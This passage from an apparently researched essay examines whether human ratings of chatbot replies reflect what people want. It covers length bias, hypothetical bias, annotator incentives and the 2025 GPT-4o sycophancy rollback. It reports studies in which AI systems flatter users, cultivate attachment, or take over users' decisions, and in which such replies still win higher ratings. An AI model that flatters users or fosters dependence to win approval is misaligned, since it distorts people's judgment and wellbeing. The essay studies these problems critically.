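| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.1 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.1 |

The model and the position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings among replies to the same request. Adding the seven features that matched the survey raised this to 22.6%. Adding instead the five features the survey hadn't asked about raised it to 23.1%, so they explained at least as much. Length also predicted ratings later in the conversations, when people compared two replies from the same model, but less strongly (1.8 points).

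The researchers next tested whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about. For example, they checked whether participants who ranked being factual above everything else gave especially high ratings to replies full of figures and names, or to models that other participants found factual. The table shows how many more points people gave for a quality when they had ranked it one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

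| How the researchers measured the quality | Extra points |
|---|---|
| The text feature designed to match it | 0.00 |
| All 12 features, weighted to predict how people perceived it | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinions of the model | 0.85 |

Stated priorities matched ratings only when the researchers used people's perceptions. The difference between 0.00 and 0.85 is too large to be due to chance, but the middle figure isn't clearly different from either. The match was also specific to each quality, since it disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with opinions about a different quality.

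The text features may have failed mainly because they were poor measures. The count of figures and capitalised words had almost no relation to whether participants found a reply factual. Opinions of a model also average many people's judgments, so they are less noisy than a single feature of a single reply. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want.

The match with other people's opinions also doesn't prove that anyone rewarded accuracy. Participants tended to see longer replies as more factual, and length was among the features most closely linked to that perception. If everyone used length as a clue to accuracy, someone who valued accuracy would favour the models that others found factual, even if nobody had checked any facts.

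Asking people to explain their choices doesn't reveal this either. The reasons they gave were closely related to the qualities they thought a reply had and barely related to its length. A participant who wrote that she chose a reply because it was informative may have described her impression correctly without knowing what produced it.

Participants' comments about length itself were more useful. A keyword search found that 24% had asked for longer or more detailed replies at least once and 7% had asked for shorter ones. The search missed about four-fifths of such requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not real requests. Even so, people who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations rewarded length less. In the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would give length 6.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned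 it, enough to roughly cancel the average preference for length. The difference was 3.5 points when the model used only earlier conversations. This suggests that preference for length is partly a matter of taste.

People also differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. If the weights they put on length follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about 9% of people prefer shorter replies. But the median participant held only six conversations, too few to identify those people. Estimates of each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations hardly correlated. The most useful personal information improved predictions of which reply someone would rate higher by 0.13 percentage points, from a base of 65.8%, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

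### Shortcut, quality or taste

A tenant might prefer the longer explanation of a rental contract because it covers a point that the short one leaves out, because she likes fuller explanations, or because she assumes that a long answer is thorough and doesn't check. Her rating would be the same in each case, but a developer should want a chatbot to learn to include the missing point, and perhaps to suit her taste, but not to exploit her assumption.

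The median PRISM reply was 57 words long, so many longer replies probably contained something useful that the shorter ones lacked. *PRISM-X* also linked length to preference, but it is again unclear whether people preferred length itself or the useful content in longer replies.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured content as well as length in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using 12,249 choices that researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. They estimated how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. One standard deviation more of this unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. Extra length had no significant effect once they controlled for content and citations. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

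The PRISM analysis had no comparable measure of unique content, so some of the effect it attributes to length may be due to content. Experts judging answers in their own field may also rely less on length than crowdworkers do. But new content isn't necessarily good. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred responses were systematically longer, but preference was negatively related to the measures most important for safety.

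Experiments can go further by changing the length on purpose. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written to three standards of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one. The researchers then kept each "excellent" document, had the model write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

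If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time (the midpoint of the two rates) at equal length. Length would then account for about two-thirds of the excellent document's original advantage over chance. But Yang and colleagues don't conclude that the lawyers were biased, because the new documents may also have contained more useful analysis.

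To rule that out, researchers have to change the length while keeping the content the same. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) did this with AI agents trying to persuade one another. The researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with meaningless filler, and the more filler there was, the more persuasive the agent became. People would notice meaningless filler, so a test with annotators needs two natural replies that make the same points in different numbers of words. Independent experts should confirm that the two replies' content matches.

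Some annotators could compare these replies without further help, while others first saw a list showing that both made the same points.

| Why people had favoured longer replies | Choice without the list | Choice with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies contained more | No preference | No preference |
| People assumed that longer replies contained more | Longer reply | No preference |
| People like fuller explanations | Longer reply | Longer reply |

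In practice the reasons will be mixed, so researchers would measure how much the preference for length falls at each step. The list might also lead some people to hide a real preference for long replies, if they took it as a hint that length shouldn't matter. Comments like those in PRISM would help identify these people, because someone who asked for more detail before the test is more likely to want it.

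## Does it matter that nothing depends on the answer?

The Norwegians who got a real chance to join an environmental organisation paid less than they had said they would. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. An annotator who picks the longer explanation of a rental contract pays nothing for it and may never use the chatbot trained on that choice. Whether the same bias affects annotators depends on why people overstate what they would pay, and economists disagree about that.

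### How much people overstate

Economists usually express hypothetical bias as the average amount people say they would pay divided by the average amount they actually pay. A 2001 meta-analysis of 29 experiments put this ratio at about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) found an average of 2.60 across 83 comparisons but a median of only 1.35. A few extreme results raise the average a great deal, and in the most extreme, people stated 25 times what they paid.

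Later estimates are lower. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies, and the average ratio was almost 2, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found an average of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons.

The averages differ partly because researchers included different experiments. Murphy and colleagues found that two comparisons in the 2001 analysis, both from one study, had ratios at least 17 times the average of similar comparisons. That study used an auction for the real payments and an open question for the hypothetical ones, so the change of format may have caused some of the gap. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same format for both. This rule and their others left 28 of 59 studies.

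The measured bias also depends on survey design. In the data that Atozou and colleagues collected, the average ratio was 2.52 in ordinary surveys and 1.42 in surveys that used a technique to reduce the bias, such as asking people how certain they were. A meta-analysis that includes more surveys with such techniques will report a smaller bias.

The bias also seems to grow with the amount people state. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to actual amounts of 1.84 when people state $7.18 and 2.59 when they state $26.55. Some of this increase may be arithmetic, because a study that happens to get unusually high stated amounts will also have a high ratio.

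Researchers agree less about other causes. Some meta-analyses found less bias for private goods than for public ones, and another found more. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that statistical models improved substantially when they included two variables from research on how people choose. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named amounts, and Penn and Hu found that choice experiments reduced it. These last two findings are mildly encouraging for AI developers, who mostly collect choices.

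### When a person has a reason to answer truthfully

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, defend an argument they first published in 2007. They call a question consequential if the person answering believes the answer may influence a decision they care about. If the answer can't influence anything, every answer leaves the person equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give, though they may still tell the truth out of habit.

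A single vote on a programme is different:

gain from voting yes = rise in the programme's chances × (value of the programme − its cost)

Suppose the escort ships in Alaska are worth $50 to a household and would cost it $30. If a yes vote raises the programme's chances by one in a million, the household can expect a tiny gain from voting yes. If the ships are worth only $20 to the household, it does better by voting no. An honest vote is therefore the best one as long as it has any influence, however small.

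This works only under certain conditions. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) proves that four conditions are together sufficient: people care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on one project, and extra yes votes make the project more likely to go ahead.

Appeals for donations fail the second condition. Someone who wants a new charity has a reason to say they would give, because saying so may help get it started and they can decide later whether to pay. Once it exists, they have a reason to let others pay. Carson and Groves therefore expect surveys to overstate how much people value a cause funded by donations, and real donations to understate it. If they are right, the Norwegian study compared two measures that were biased in opposite directions.

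Carson and Groves also call experiments in which people know their answers have no consequences "completely useless" for judging surveys that governments might act on. But under their theory, people with nothing at stake have no reason to give one answer rather than another, which doesn't explain why such people so often err in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues cite a review in which 34 of 39 comparisons showed overstatement. Something other than incentives, perhaps a wish to seem generous, must be affecting the answers.

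### A test with real trees

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in Quebec City in 2009. They asked 220 people to vote on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, along streams or roads. Each project would cost the participant between 10 and 75 Canadian dollars.

Three groups could end up paying. In the first, the researchers rolled a die to select one project, then rolled two more to decide whether it went ahead, with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. In the second, each vote added a poker chip to a bag, and one draw decided the outcome. The third group knew that votes would decide which project went ahead, but not how. A fourth group answered the same questions in an ordinary survey, with no payment. The researchers told all four groups that policymakers would see the results. Three of the projects were eventually planted.

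The three paying groups gave statistically equivalent values, so people didn't seem to need to know the exact rule. The survey group's values differed significantly from theirs, but the values from survey respondents who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy did not.

This supports Carson and Groves less firmly than it might seem to. The researchers didn't assign people their beliefs, and those who expect governments to listen may differ in other ways, such as taking surveys more seriously. Dropping the sceptics also left a smaller group, in which a real difference is harder to detect. And in theory even a very small chance of influence should have been enough. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers cut the gap between stated and real spending by 95% in Penn and Hu's analysis. But researchers have rarely tested such methods, which account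 for only 17 of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected.

### What an annotator's answer can change

Whether an annotator's choice is consequential depends on who the annotator is.

| Annotator | What the answer can change | What the person probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | A model they may never use and, in some jobs, whether they keep the work | That someone may check their answers, but not what any one label does |
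| Arena voter | A public ranking of models, and the training of some of them | That votes affect the ranking, but perhaps not that companies train on them |
| User rating a reply they needed | Which reply the conversation continues from, and perhaps later versions of the assistant | Which reply helped, but not what the company does with the rating |

A paid worker usually earns the same fee whichever reply they choose. When the choice does affect their income, it may encourage them to misreport their preferences. For example, OpenAI screened InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers, which gave applicants a reason to guess what the researchers liked and hide their own preferences.

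Arena voters receive no money, and they already have both replies when they vote. Their votes still have effects, since companies such as NVIDIA train models on them. A voter who doesn't know this can't be influenced by it, and Carson and Groves's argument depends on what the person believes.

The user has the most at stake. A tenant who must answer her landlord tonight has good reason to read two explanations carefully and find out which is right. But she can use either one no matter which she clicks, so she has much less reason to report what she found. If the rating screen is in her way, she may click anything to get past it.

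People who know their answers have a small influence may have enough reason to answer honestly but not carefully. Suppose a better chatbot would be worth $10 to an Arena voter, and one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it. The vote is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. That is enough reason to click on the reply she prefers, since clicking on the other is no easier, but not enough to spend five minutes checking facts. The Alaskan respondents didn't face quite the same choice, because an interviewer explained the facts to them.

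### Annotators who want to change the model

People can also answer less honestly when their answers influence the outcome. Vossler and colleagues show that when people vote on several projects, honesty is guaranteed only if each vote affects one possible policy and no policy depends on more than one of the votes. Annotation doesn't meet these conditions, because all the labels go into training the same model.

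Suppose an annotator thinks chatbots are too wordy. She finds the longer explanation of the rental contract slightly better, but she knows that choosing it will encourage long replies to everyone, so she does best to choose the shorter one. Her vote then correctly reflects how she wants the chatbot to behave in general, but it is wrong about which of these two replies she finds better. Similarly, someone who considers a chatbot politically biased could vote against every reply that shows that bias, however good the reply is otherwise.

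Rating scales also make it easy to exaggerate. Suppose ten people score a reply from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the average. Nine give it 50, and the tenth thinks it deserves 70. If the tenth person answers honestly, the average is 52. If they answer 100, the average is 55, which is closer to the 70 they want. Annotators can't exaggerate in this way when they only choose between two replies. The same problem could affect the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to name, if annotators knew that larger amounts had more influence on training.

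*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 model by Hao and Duan in which annotators misreport their preferences to shift the combined result in their favor. The developer responds by learning, over repeated rounds, which annotator is the most accurate. Hao and Duan model manipulation as a possibility and don't measure how common it is. Their remedy also requires some standard of accuracy, which is hard to find when annotators want different things.

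### Paying people to be careful

Most research on incentives for annotators concerns effort. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people judged whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Some had detailed rules about steps, kerbs and handrails, some had incomplete rules, and others had only the general standard that a wheelchair user could enter without help. Half could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

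| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| With the bonus | 80.1% |
| Without the bonus | 78.2% |

People offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph but were only two percentage points more accurate. The bonus may have given them little reason to be more accurate. Someone who is right 78% of the time already has a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten, and raising their accuracy to 80% increases that chance only to 68%, which adds about 18p to their expected bonus.

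The rules had a large benefit, but the researchers measured it against labels that one of them had given the photographs using the same detailed rules. Those rules required every ramp to have a handrail. A person who had only the general standard might reasonably judge that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without one, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. So the experiment shows that people apply a policy better when they have read it, but it can't show that rules help people express their own views.

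*How Humans Help LLMs* treats this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent to do work. The principal is the company, which can't see how carefully its agent, the annotator, works. In the model, the annotator judges some comparisons properly and answers the rest at random, and the company checks a sample of answers before deciding what to pay.

Checking annotators against an expert works badly when people legitimately differ. If 60% of people prefer reply A, a careful annotator and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for an annotator who tosses a coin. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves instead. If careful annotators always repeated their choices, they would score 100%, and coin-tossers would score 50%.

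Careful people change their minds about close calls, so a bonus for consistency would more reliably reward people who always pick the longer reply than people who think about each choice.

The form of the payment also matters. With a pass-or-fail bonus, annotators can reduce their effort until their work is just good enough to pass, and they can safely aim closer to the threshold when the company checks more answers. Liu and colleagues calculate how much the company loses because it can't observe effort directly. If their formulas held exactly, checking 100 answers instead of 10 would cut that loss by a factor of about 4.5 with a pass-or-fail bonus, and by a factor of 10 if pay rose in proportion to measured quality.

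### Questions with known answers

Several of the same researchers tried a bonus in practice in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Ninety online workers each judged which reply was safer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were checks, and a worker who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 workers, the checks were golden questions, ordinary-looking comparisons whose answers the researchers already knew. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which reply to select, as in a standard survey attention check.

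| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven, if passed | Accuracy on the other seven, if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better than attention checks did. A worker who skims can spot an instruction and obey it, but has to read a golden question to answer it. The attention checks may also have failed some careful workers. The researchers chose at random which reply the added line named, so it sometimes told workers to select the harmful one. A conscientious worker who had just been asked to pick the safer reply might refuse and therefore fail the check.

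The 4.1-point advantage is small for an experiment of this size, where one answer changes a worker's accuracy by 14 points. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the results show which check better identifies careful workers, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

The researchers chose as golden questions the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions had the highest confidence. This is sensible for clear-cut safety cases, but it would be circular for matters of taste, because the developer would be paying people to agree with a model of earlier people's preferences.

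### What "hypothetical" means without a price

An annotator comparing two replies can't overstate what they would pay, because neither reply has a price. The evidence on comparisons is also fairly reassuring. According to Vossler and colleagues, the few studies that checked choice experiments against real decisions found that stated choices tended to exaggerate what people would pay in total, but gave about the right value for one feature relative to another. The closest equivalent of the exaggerated total would come from asking people whether they would use a chatbot at all.

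A reply can burden the person who uses it in ways that an annotator may not experience. A long answer takes time to read when someone is in a hurry, and a cautious one may send a tenant to a lawyer she can't afford. A person who only has to judge the replies can favour thoroughness and caution without bearing these burdens, much as a survey respondent can support a good cause without donating to it. This is a conjecture, but annotators may therefore give too little weight to whatever makes a reply burdensome to use.

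Researchers could test whether this matters by asking two groups to choose between the same short and long explanations of a rental contract. They would tell one group beforehand that it would have to write to the landlord using only the explanation it chose. If that group picked the short explanation more often, the other group's choices would be hypothetical in a way that matters for training, because people choose differently when they have to use the explanation. A bonus for answering golden questions correctly might make the other group read more carefully, but its members still wouldn't have to use the explanation they chose.

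## Do ratings agree with other evidence of what people want?

A tenant may rate one explanation of her rental contract higher and then use the other. To determine which she prefers, a researcher has to decide how far to trust her rating and how far to trust her choice. A criterion test compares one measure with another that is treated as the truth, while a convergent test checks whether two measures agree without treating either as the truth.

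### Surveys compared with behaviour

Economists used to treat values inferred from behaviour as the true values when checking what people said in surveys. In *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996) collected 83 studies that had valued much the same good in both ways, for a total of 616 comparisons. Most of the goods were outdoor recreation, such as a day's fishing, which economists can value from what visitors spend on travel.

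The ratio of the survey value to the value inferred from behaviour was 0.89 on average, with a median of 0.75. Experiments in which people said they would pay about twice what they paid gave a different result because they compared stated payments with real ones, whereas most of these studies compared stated payments with an economist's estimate. To value a lake from people's trips, an economist has to put a price on the hours they spent driving and decide which other lakes they might have visited. Carson, Flores and colleagues note in a 1995 draft that one study, designed to show how much such judgments matter, supplied four of the ten largest ratios and seven of the ten smallest. Economists therefore came to treat these comparisons as convergent tests, which check whether two imperfect measures agree.

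A developer cares more about whether two measures rank things in the same order. Here the rank correlation was 0.78. Some of that agreement came from the wide range of goods, from fishing trips to houses outside an earthquake zone, since any sensible method would value the houses more. But when Carson and colleagues dropped every comparison with a value above 500, the correlation fell only to 0.72.

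A few studies came closer to a criterion test by checking what people did next. In one, 70–75% of people said they would vote for a bond to pay for cleaner water, and 73% of voters did. In another, 72% of those who promised money to reduce acid rain gave it several weeks later, and 92% did so if the researchers had stressed that people would have to pay. Of the Norwegians who said they would pay to join an environmental organisation, only 10% joined when asked a month later. Stated intentions matched behaviour most closely for the vote, as Carson and Groves would expect, since people have less reason to answer honestly about a donation than about a vote.

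Two measures can also agree because they share an error. Carson and colleagues mention lake users who don't know that the water contains an invisible toxin. They may drive a long way to the lake and also tell an interviewer they would pay a lot to use it. The values estimated from their travel and from their answers could match closely and both be too high.

Ratings and rankings of AI replies can also agree because people favour longer replies in both. Suppose two replies are equally accurate, and people favour the longer one 80% of the time, whether they are rating or ranking. Even if the ratings and rankings are otherwise unrelated, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), though neither measures accuracy.

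### Four models judged in several ways

The researchers behind *PRISM-X* compared several measures of what people wanted from a chatbot. They brought back 530 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original, a small Llama model that Meta had already trained on human feedback
- a version trained further on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants
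- a version trained on the same ratings, with an adjustment learned from each person's own
- a Llama model that had no further training but received a written description of the participant

Participants completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed a request, saw a reply from each of four models and chose their favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

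The payment question in *PRISM-X* used a procedure that rewards honesty when the money is real. The researcher draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price only if they offered at least that much. A person who misstates what they would pay risks a bad purchase if the offer is too high or missing a good one if it is too low. Nobody bought anything in *PRISM-X*, so participants did not have this incentive to answer honestly.

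| Measure | Original | Pooled training | Individual training | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to the original | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to the original | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, relative to the original | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

All four measures ranked the models in the same order, but the two trained models were so close that their order could be due to chance.

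Individuals were less consistent than the averages, because most of their inconsistencies cancelled out over some 2,000 sessions. A person's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, even though they gave both answers about the same conversations in the same sitting. The top model by rating was also the top model by payment 72.3% of the time, which is about as much agreement as anyone could expect when people's ratings and rankings matched only 69% of the time.

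The payments therefore added little to the ratings. This fits what Kahneman and his colleagues found. People ranked public issues in much the same order whether they said how much they would pay or gave a rating, so a hypothetical payment may be a rating expressed in dollars.

People's behaviour agreed much less with what they said. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The top model on these measures matched the top model on the stated measures only about 30–39% of the time. The researchers estimated chance agreement at about 17%, but two unrelated picks from four equally popular models would match 25% of the time, so the true link could be very weak. The model with individual training attracted more attention and more writing than the original, but the model with pooled training did not, despite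 its higher ratings.

This could mean that the ratings were wrong, but the behaviour was also a poor measure. The researchers had told participants to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, so participants were less able to show a preference by ignoring one. Someone might also write more to a model because it had misunderstood them. A better measure would be which model people went back to when nobody was paying them.

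### What the higher ratings rewarded

The two trained models wrote longer opening replies than the original, averaging 355 characters compared with 306. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a reply by 1.57, so an extra 49 would multiply them by about 1.25. The model with pooled training had 1.31 times the original's odds of being chosen, so length could account for most of its advantage. The model with individual training had 1.46 times the original's odds and kept a significant lead after the researchers adjusted for length.

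The researchers also had an AI model score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. A sycophantic model agrees too readily and flatters the user. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a friend, for instance by claiming to have had the same experiences as the user. The last column is the product of the two before it, and roughly estimates how much each trait added to the trained models' ratings.

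| Trait | Increase in the trained models | Rating points per step | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These estimates, which adjust for reply length, suggest that people mostly rewarded the trained models for more specific replies, which most developers would want, but also for flattery and friendliness. The evidence is correlational, and the AI model that scored the traits may not have distinguished sycophancy from ordinary politeness.

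Rankings favoured the same traits as ratings, and length also predicted which opening reply people chose. Comparing these measures would not show whether people were wrong to like longer or more flattering replies.

Simulated users were no better at exposing the problem. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the models. Averaged across participants, its rankings correlated almost perfectly with people's, but when it was given a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time. A developer who checked human ratings against these simulated ones would find the averages reassuringly similar, partly because GPT-4o rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as people did.

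### An update that passed its user tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. These results were favourable, as were most of the automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the model.

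OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should and had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

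The episode is an example of different measures sharing an error. Thumbs ratings, choices and usage all came from people in their first days with the model. Before the release, the evidence against the update came from testers who judged it by the company's written principles and their own sense of how it should behave.

It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It published no figures and did not show that users would have come to dislike the model. It withdrew the update because the model was too flattering and had not met the company's expectations. It had monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release. OpenAI also said that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause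 distress.

### Whether flattery makes people worse off

Researchers have since measured ratings and consequences in the same experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In two further experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an endorsing or a disapproving reply.

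In the live conversations, people rated the endorsing AI's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Afterwards, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

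For the imagined disputes, there was some reason to call this bad judgment, because readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong, but nobody checked who was at fault in the real quarrels. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so they can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral AI that set out several perspectives without taking sides, and still found the harm described in its title.

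More encouragingly, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking to a sycophantic AI brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, gifts and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided alone. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it reduced the gap between opposing participants' choices from about 1.03 standard deviations to 0.81. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

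These findings are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one. Biased advice can be worse than frank advice but still better than none, particularly if it contains facts the person didn't know.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an AI instructed to be more sycophantic. The benefit nearly disappeared, and people's ratings agreed with that result. They rated this version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, a choice that the researchers sometimes carried out.

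People may like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. They first tested each version by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. They then had 200 people discuss policy with one version and another 198 use one for feedback on emails.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
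| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be gently agreeable | 44.7% |
| Told to agree even at the cost of accuracy | 8.7% |

On a five-point scale, people in the policy discussions rated the most accurate version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. But they rated the two agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that people who saw an AI as excited tended to view it favourably, while those who saw it as obsequious did not.

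The low ratings matched little else that Naveed and Fain measured. People exchanged about as many messages with the most accurate version as with the others, changed their opinions about as often, and wrote emails that an AI grader rated about the same. A developer going only by satisfaction would have rejected this version, even though the emails gave no reason to prefer any of the four. The participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its honesty, since the instructions changed both. They also never saw it hold out against a false claim in the factual test, so they were not knowingly choosing error.

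### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A single session can't show how people will feel after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make the chatbot more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned each person to one setting.

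At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. A developer who collected ratings on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy these models later.

Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy relationships as attachment deepens. But here people felt less understood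 as the weeks passed, and a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, though that isn't evidence of harm.

Ratings from ordinary use raise a similar concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and some complained that "it wasn't me".

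Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the approval. People may be rating how a conversation feels before they know how it turns out, or they may really want someone else to decide. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The people who rate conversations also may not be typical users.

### Which measure should count

Behaviour is a strong candidate for the standard against which to check ratings, because returning to a chatbot takes time and paying for it takes money, while a thumbs up takes almost no effort. Developers who rely on behaviour also don't have to decide what is good for other people. But people return to things out of habit or compulsion. If people can come to want something more while liking it less, a developer who trains a model to bring them back could make it harder to stop using without making it better.

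People's later judgments avoid part of this problem. A tenant who has heard from her landlord knows more about the advice than when she first rated it. But a sycophantic chatbot can also affect the later judgment. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the AI that took their side as "objective" or "fair". Someone who never apologised because a chatbot took her side may still think a year later that the chatbot was right, and her two ratings would then agree because both contain the same error.

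Outcomes are the best criterion when everyone agrees on what a good outcome is, as with the questions that had right answers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. In a quarrel, someone has to decide whether an apology is a good outcome, and it may not be if the other person was cruel. A developer that trains a chatbot to get more users to apologize has replaced the users' values with its own. Sharma and colleagues also consider this a danger, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

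The choice therefore depends on what the reply is for. If a rating conflicts with a fact, developers should go with the fact. If people like a joke and nothing else depends on it, their rating is probably enough. For advice and companionship, developers need measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a rating on the day, a rating a month later and an outcome that the user chose in advance. When these disagree, averaging them would hide the most useful information, which is that people's immediate reactions differ from their longer-term aims.

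Researchers could separate habit from preference by asking people, between sessions, which of two assistants they want for the next month, and then giving them only that one. If people who used the flattering assistant every day chose the other, their daily use would be a poor guide to what they wanted. If they chose the flattering one again after a month with each, knowing how its advice had turned out, their ratings would be much harder to dismiss as a mistake.

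## Do labelling errors cancel out in training?

If a fifth of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, some researchers would improve the questions, while others would keep the labels and add error terms to the reward model. The choice depends mainly on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors make the differences between replies look smaller but don't change their order, and collecting more labels compensates for them. If the errors mostly favour one kind of reply, the reward model learns to favour it too.

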